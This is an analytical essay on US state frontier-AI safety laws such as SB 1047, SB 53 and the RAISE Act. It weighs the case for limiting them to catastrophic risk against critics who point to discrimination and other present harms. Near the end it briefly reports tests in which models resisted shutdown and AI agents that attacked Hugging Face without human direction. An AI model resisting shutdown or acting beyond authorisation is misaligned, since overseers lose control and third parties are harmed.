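The midterm result explains the move to floor preemption but little else. In June, Axios already expected a Democratic House to prefer its own framework to Trahan's bipartisan deal. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, says he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Voters seem to have cared about AI, since 56 percent in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But data centers are a local issue about electricity and land, and the poll doesn't show whether voters worry more about bias or bioweapons.

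The new majorities do not guarantee a law. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress in January unless both houses pass it first. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and wants federal rules on catastrophic risk with independently verified standards. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive AI law within a year.

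## Why drafters kept the laws narrow, and how critics answer

The FRONTIER Act would apply California's definition of catastrophic risk nationwide, so the reasons for that definition now matter outside the state. The committee analyses of SB 53 justify its list of dangerous conduct but barely discuss why the law should cover only catastrophes. The sponsors explained that choice mostly in interviews, opinion articles and floor debate.

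### What the sponsors said

In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a podcast interview, Wiener said start-up founders and employees of AI labs had asked him to talk about safety. He went to a series of dinners where they worried that the public was relying on the labs' non-binding pledges. SB 1047 grew out of those conversations, so its focus partly reflects who asked for a law. Wiener said San Franciscans were also nervous about algorithmic discrimination, the rapid loss of jobs and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves.

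Senator Scott Wiener's main argument was that the labs had already promised to test for catastrophic risks and the state should hold them to it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a release from his office, describes SB 53 as codifying those voluntary commitments. A law built this way covers whatever the companies had chosen to promise, and their safety frameworks were mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

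Assembly Member Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with Gounardes, addressed its narrow scope in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). He said the act was "just handling part" of what the state had to do about AI. He said he had other bills on deepfakes and data transparency, and colleagues had bills on the workforce, but hardly anyone was dealing with the dangers of the most powerful models.

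Six months earlier, in *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he had sorted AI bills by whether they addressed present or future harms. Most of his colleagues' bills concerned present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. He chose future harms because fewer people were working on them, but said that present harms mattered too. He had made the same distinction in an interview with City & State (2025).

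Gounardes and Bores used stronger language when they wrote for the public. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, they warned that AI in the wrong hands poses "existential risks to humanity". But when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, they also warned in a joint New York State Senate statement, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, that AI systems can discriminate and manipulate, and called the ban a gamble with civil rights. Another of their Senate releases, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, quoted a warning that the chance to set effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely".

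Adam Billen of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, told TechCrunch in October 2025 that the act dealt with a particular subset of risks and that it would be a bad idea to replace every other state AI bill with it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, argued that the science of AI safety was changing too fast for legislators to write detailed technical rules. That is a reason to keep the duties light, but it has no bearing on which harms to cover.

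### Motives that opponents attribute to them

Opponents of SB 1047 offered a different explanation. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissed the bill's supporters with the remark "EA just doing EA things". EA is effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has a wing preoccupied with human extinction. Tan was responding to a list of supporting organizations with ties to the movement, some funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

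The funding does not establish what legislators were thinking. Wiener denied being a "doomer" in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), and said he was concerned about tangible harm, such as an attack that shuts down the power grid. Bores's federal AI policy plan, summarized in Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026), included company reports on AI-related job changes and an "AI dividend" funded by taxes on large AI companies. Someone who cared only about extinction would have had little reason to propose these measures.

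Others suspected the opposite, that large companies wanted SB 1047 to burden smaller rivals. Wiener answered that Google and Meta opposed it. That reply worked in 2024 but would be weaker for later laws, since OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, from August 2024, notes that critics on the left considered Wiener too close to the tech industry, partly because the bill let companies report on their own safety practices. Wiener can hardly have been both hostile to AI and working for the industry, and neither accusation shows whether the definition of harm is a good one.

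### Catastrophes cannot be undone

The strongest reason for treating catastrophes separately is that lawsuits are a weak deterrent against them. Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in 1986. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its assets. Its own expected loss is therefore $100 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Lawsuits also cannot compensate people who die, so the state needs rules that apply before anything happens.

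Bores made a version of this argument when the New York Assembly debated the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly Member Jake Blumencranz asked about a model that brings down a plane with 87 passengers, which fell below the bill's threshold of 100. Bores answered that the common law already handled liability after the fact, and that the bill only specified the extreme cases developers had to plan for. When Blumencranz suggested that the number was a little arbitrary, Bores replied that any number would be a choice.

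Critics can reply that lawsuits also fail to deter many ordinary harms, because few victims find out, sue and win. In the earlier example, a hiring tool wrongly rejected 100,000 people, who lost $1.5 billion in pay. If one victim in 50 finds out, sues and wins, the companies responsible pay $30 million. That is a fiftieth of the harm, the same share the developer bears in the catastrophe example. Class actions can raise that share, but only if someone discovers the pattern. Ordinary harms can also be irreversible. A family that loses a son to suicide after months of chatbot conversations has suffered a loss as permanent as a death in a pandemic.

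The best response is that society can learn from repeated harms. Regulators can study a tool's first thousand rejections and fix it before the next thousand, whereas the first engineered pandemic may be the only warning. That is a good reason to give catastrophes priority in rules that apply in advance, but it does not justify having no such rules for discrimination, because regulators can learn from the rejections only if somebody collects the results.

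The enacted laws also apply the argument only in part. If catastrophes need prevention, the obvious measure is a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and none of the three states has one.

### Other laws already cover discrimination

During the same debate, Assembly Member Brian Maher asked whether a company could face penalties because a spreadsheet sorted names in a way that disadvantaged an ethnic group. Bores said that the bill had no clauses on bias or discrimination, which were "real problems" but "the subject of other legislation". The argument is that civil rights law, consumer protection law, courts and agencies already deal with such harms, while nobody was checking whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. In the release from Wiener's office, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also pointed to the lack of oversight, saying that AI companies faced fewer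 legal requirements than sandwich shops.

The comparison helps the drafters less than it seems to. Murder, terrorism and building biological weapons are also illegal, and Wiener said in 2024 that developers could already be sued under much broader liability than SB 1047 would create. Existing law prohibits both kinds of harm, but it mostly does not require companies to look for the danger in advance and report what they find.

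Colorado's 2024 law would have created that duty for discrimination, but legislators removed the duty before it took effect. A rejected applicant in Denver can still bring a discrimination claim, though she will have to get the evidence herself, with little prospect of federal help. Discrimination law still exists in late 2026, as the drafters assumed, but their premise that someone is using it to check AI systems has become weaker since they relied on it.

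Opponents of discrimination bills also argue that existing law is adequate, and Governor Youngkin gave this as a reason for vetoing Virginia's bill. If drafters of catastrophe laws leave discrimination to other bills, and opponents of those bills say existing law already covers it, no law may ever require testing for it.

The drafters can partly answer this criticism by pointing to Illinois, which bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and to California's regulations on automated employment decisions. Neither state needed a frontier AI law to adopt these rules, which reach small tools that no computing threshold would cover. Leaving other harms to separate rules works where a state has adopted both those rules and a frontier AI law.

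### Developers control catastrophic capabilities

A third justification is that duties should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. Only a model's developer can test, before release, whether it helps people make nerve agents. An employer chooses the job criteria, sets the cutoff and decides how much weight to give a score, so the employer is the better target for a law on hiring. When critics told Wiener in 2024 to regulate applications instead of models, he replied that the two approaches were "not mutually exclusive", and added that many of the same critics were also fighting the bills on applications.

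The principle is sound, but it does not justify the line the statutes draw. OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT and runs the service, with no employer or other intermediary involved, so it controls what the chatbot tells a suicidal teenager at least as much as what it tells a would-be terrorist. If control were the test, a frontier law would cover harms from the developer's own consumer products, as the Utah bill and Didech's proposal in Illinois did for minors. Some bias also comes from training, which the customer cannot see.

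Open-source developers argue that even these narrow laws demand too much. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, objected that the RAISE Act would make a developer assess every smaller model that others distilled from its own, which it called "clearly an impossibility". A company that has published its model's parameters can no longer control what others do with them.

The developer still decides whether to publish an open model, and that decision is the last effective safeguard. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that determined people could strip the safety training from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. SB 1047 largely tied responsibility to control. Its shutdown duty applied only while the developer controlled the model, and responsibility passed to anyone who spent enough on modifying it.

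### A short list is easier to administer and defend

A definite list tells companies what to plan for and gives a small state office a manageable job. It may also survive a constitutional challenge more easily. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can usually require businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. In the 2025 interview, law professor Alan Rozenshtein asked Wiener how SB 53 would fare under that test. Wiener thought that requiring companies to disclose safety information was no more objectionable than requiring financial filings. He also said the act lets a company say that it has no safety policy. That would reduce the First Amendment problem, but the act's text requires large developers to write a safety policy.

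The topic of a disclosure can affect whether a law requiring it survives in court. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Requiring AI companies to publish what they count as a biased answer would look rather like that law, unlike requiring them to describe how they test whether their models help with nerve agents. xAI's suit against Colorado is another example, because the state's law on discrimination exposed it to an equal protection claim that nobody could make against a law on weapons.

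But this argument works against only some discrimination laws. A requirement to publish the percentages of women and men who pass a screening tool resembles an ordinary disclosure, because those percentages are facts. No judge has ruled on xAI's claims, so the Colorado case shows that a discrimination law can attract a constitutional challenge, but it is still unclear whether the law would survive one.

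It is also doubtful that catastrophe is the more definite category. A developer has to decide whether a risk is "material", whether help is "expert-level", and whether many deaths would count as one incident. The business groups that opposed SB 53 called some of the act's terms inherently subjective. By contrast, federal guidelines from 1978 gave employers a rule of thumb for discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In the earlier example, the women's rate was 67 percent of the men's, so the tool would fail. Anyone with the results can check this, but there is no way to calculate the chance that a model will help kill more than 50 people.

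The list does make clear which harms fall outside it. A company knows, for example, that SB 53 does not cover its hiring product. This certainty helps the company and an emergency office with few staff, but it comes from leaving harms out, so it cannot by itself justify the omissions.

### A narrow bill can pass

Bores told Tech Brew that a single comprehensive AI bill made as little sense as "one economy bill". He worried that legislators would fail on many issues if they bundled everything together. Bores says in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that his own bill passed with the votes of most Republicans and nearly every Democrat. He had sent drafts to all the major developers from August 2024 and revised the text after each round of comments.

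Wiener learned a similar lesson from the veto. He told the 2025 interviewers that SB 1047 was a liability law, which "didn't fly", so SB 53 became a transparency law. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that he was still negotiating with tech opponents two weeks before the session ended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

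These accounts conflate two ways a bill can be narrow, by covering few harms or by requiring little of the companies it covers. The table separates the two.

| Bill | Harm covered | Main duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Reasonable care, audits, ban on unsafe release | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Catastrophe | Safety plan, ban on unsafe release | Signed, then rewritten |
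| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Disclosure and incident reports | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Disclosure, incident reports, audits | Signed |
| Utah HB 286 | Catastrophe and harm to children | Published plans and incident reports | Died |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | Reasonable care, impact assessments | Signed, replaced before taking effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Effects of automated decisions | Notices and explanations | Signed |
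| California AB 2930 | Discrimination | Impact assessments, ban on discriminatory tools | Died |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination at work | Ban on discriminatory effects, notices | In force |

Nine bills are too few to prove anything statistically, but they suggest a pattern. Of the two catastrophe bills that banned unsafe release, one failed and the other lost the ban. Colorado's discrimination law survived only after legislators removed its main duties. Bills with light duties did better for both kinds of harm. SB 1047 failed even though it covered only catastrophes. AB 2930 failed even after amendments that limited it to employment and, as Consumer Watchdog reported, exempted state and local agencies and removed enforcement by the Attorney General.

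Colorado therefore supports the fifth argument less than one might expect. A broad discrimination law passed there, with a Democratic governor's reluctant signature, so a broad law can pass. The cost of its duties, and then the lawsuit, made the law hard to keep. HB 3773 is the main exception to the pattern, since it bans a discriminatory result outright. It probably succeeded because it amended a civil rights statute that Illinois employers already had to obey.

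The argument also depends on legislators widening a narrow law later. Bores said it would be a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. Instead, New York shortened its list of crimes within nine months of passing the act, and so far no state has added a new kind of harm to its definition of catastrophe. SB 53 became law only fourteen months ago, so it is early to call this pattern permanent.

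### Three complaints about what is missing

Critics of catastrophe-only laws make three complaints that are easy to confuse.

The simplest criticism is that the laws leave out harms that are already happening. This criticism predates the laws. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers known for a paper on the dangers of large language models, objected that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the spread of biased synthetic media. In 2025 Luskin made a similar criticism of SB 53's whistleblower chapter. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, AI researchers had wanted protection for people who report how AI amplifies inequality as well as for those who warn of future dangers.

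The drafters concede that the laws leave out harms short of catastrophe, so their dispute with critics is over whether other laws make up for this. The answer varies by state and by harm. Illinois has a law on discrimination at work, but the San Francisco analyst who reported fatal medical advice had almost no law to rely on.

A stronger complaint is that talk of catastrophe takes attention and political effort away from present harms. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that warnings about AI destroying humanity helped technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing. In October 2023, more than 100 groups and individuals, including Britain's main union federation, the Trades Union Congress, protested that the British government's upcoming AI safety summit was preoccupied with remote existential risks and had shut out the workers and communities AI affected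 most.

The best direct test concerns public opinion. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and present harms remained the greater concern. Because the study measured reactions just after people read a few headlines, it could not show how governors use their political capital or how committee chairs use a legislative session.

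The legislative record fits the displacement theory poorly. Colorado weakened its discrimination law under pressure from businesses, xAI and the Justice Department, with no frontier safety law competing for attention. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the main bills on automated discrimination and chaired the committee that approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have protocols for suicidal users. He vetoed SB 7, the automated management bill sponsored by the state's union federation, but his stated objection was the burden on business.

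Unions supported SB 53 rather than treating it as a rival to their own work. The committee's list of supporters includes the California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, along with Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and TechEquity Action. All five also work on everyday harms. The large national civil rights organizations, such as the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, appear on neither side. Their absence is consistent with displacement, but also with indifference to a bill that did not affect their work.

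A narrow law could limit what other governments can do about the harms it omits, and it could also draw attention away from those harms. The first effect is easier to show because it appears in legal texts. Illinois took away its cities' power to regulate frontier models in a law that covers only catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting clause might stop states from requiring reports of much smaller harms.

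Critics also complain that a narrow, lenient law lets companies look regulated. Newsom made the same charge against SB 1047, although he was referring to which models it covered. Consumer Watchdog, which supported that bill, noted that it still relied heavily on companies' self-reporting. SB 53 relies on self-reporting more, and Wiener's office stresses in its release that the act adds no new liability for harm.

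Some evidence supports this complaint. Illinois's SB 3444 would have let companies use published safety documents as a shield against lawsuits, and xAI signed only the safety chapter of Europe's Code of Practice. Sponsors answer that the laws at least stop companies from quietly abandoning their promises, which Bores compared to cigarette makers hiding what their own research showed. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the act was a floor and far from all that was needed. After Illinois passed SB 315, he joined Wiener, Gounardes and the Illinois senator Mary Edly-Allen in a letter urging AI companies to reach an agreement among themselves that outsiders would verify, according to Wiener's office. The four would not have needed to send it if they thought their laws had dealt with catastrophic risk.

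### Critics who find the laws too broad

The louder opposition in 2024 came from people who thought SB 1047 covered too much. Fortune reported that Fei-Fei Li, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied that the bill was simple or narrow. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Li called it "troubling" and feared that it would concentrate the technology in a few large companies. Supporters described the bill as narrow. In Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, a speaker named Kagan said developers had to test for an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks".

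Kagan counted the harms on the list, while the critics considered how many uses a developer might have to foresee to rule those harms out. The critics have a point, since a general-purpose model can contribute to an attack in countless ways. But some of their claims were mistaken. Brookings notes that Li spoke of harm to "budding coders" who would have to predict every possible use of a model, although the bill exempted anyone who had not spent very large sums on computing, and it required reasonable care rather than certainty.

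Other critics doubt that such catastrophes will happen. In the Assembly debate on the RAISE Act, Lester Chang said he could imagine AI being used for scams and theft, "but I don't see deaths". The AI Alliance called the act's safety premise a "red-herring". Bores answered similar doubts in the debate by citing bioterrorism and tests in which models resisted being shut down. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction, so an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the listed kinds of conduct, is no longer hypothetical. But nobody died, and there is still no public case of a frontier model helping to cause mass casualties.

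Other opponents of the bills agree that AI could kill thousands of people and that targeted rules are necessary. The law professor Peter Salib, in an essay that LawAI republished, finds their opposition puzzling. His main example is Kevin Frazier, who opposed the RAISE Act. Frazier's questions in a 2025 interview he co-hosted with Rozenshtein suggest he objects partly because training decisions affect the whole country and arguably belong to Congress. Rozenshtein thought states were well placed to regulate how landlords and employers use AI but less so to regulate the development of frontier models.

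On that view, states should be writing laws like Colorado's and leaving laws like SB 53 to the federal government. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better, but pointed out that California had passed its own data privacy and net neutrality laws in 2018, and Congress had still not passed a law on either seven years later.
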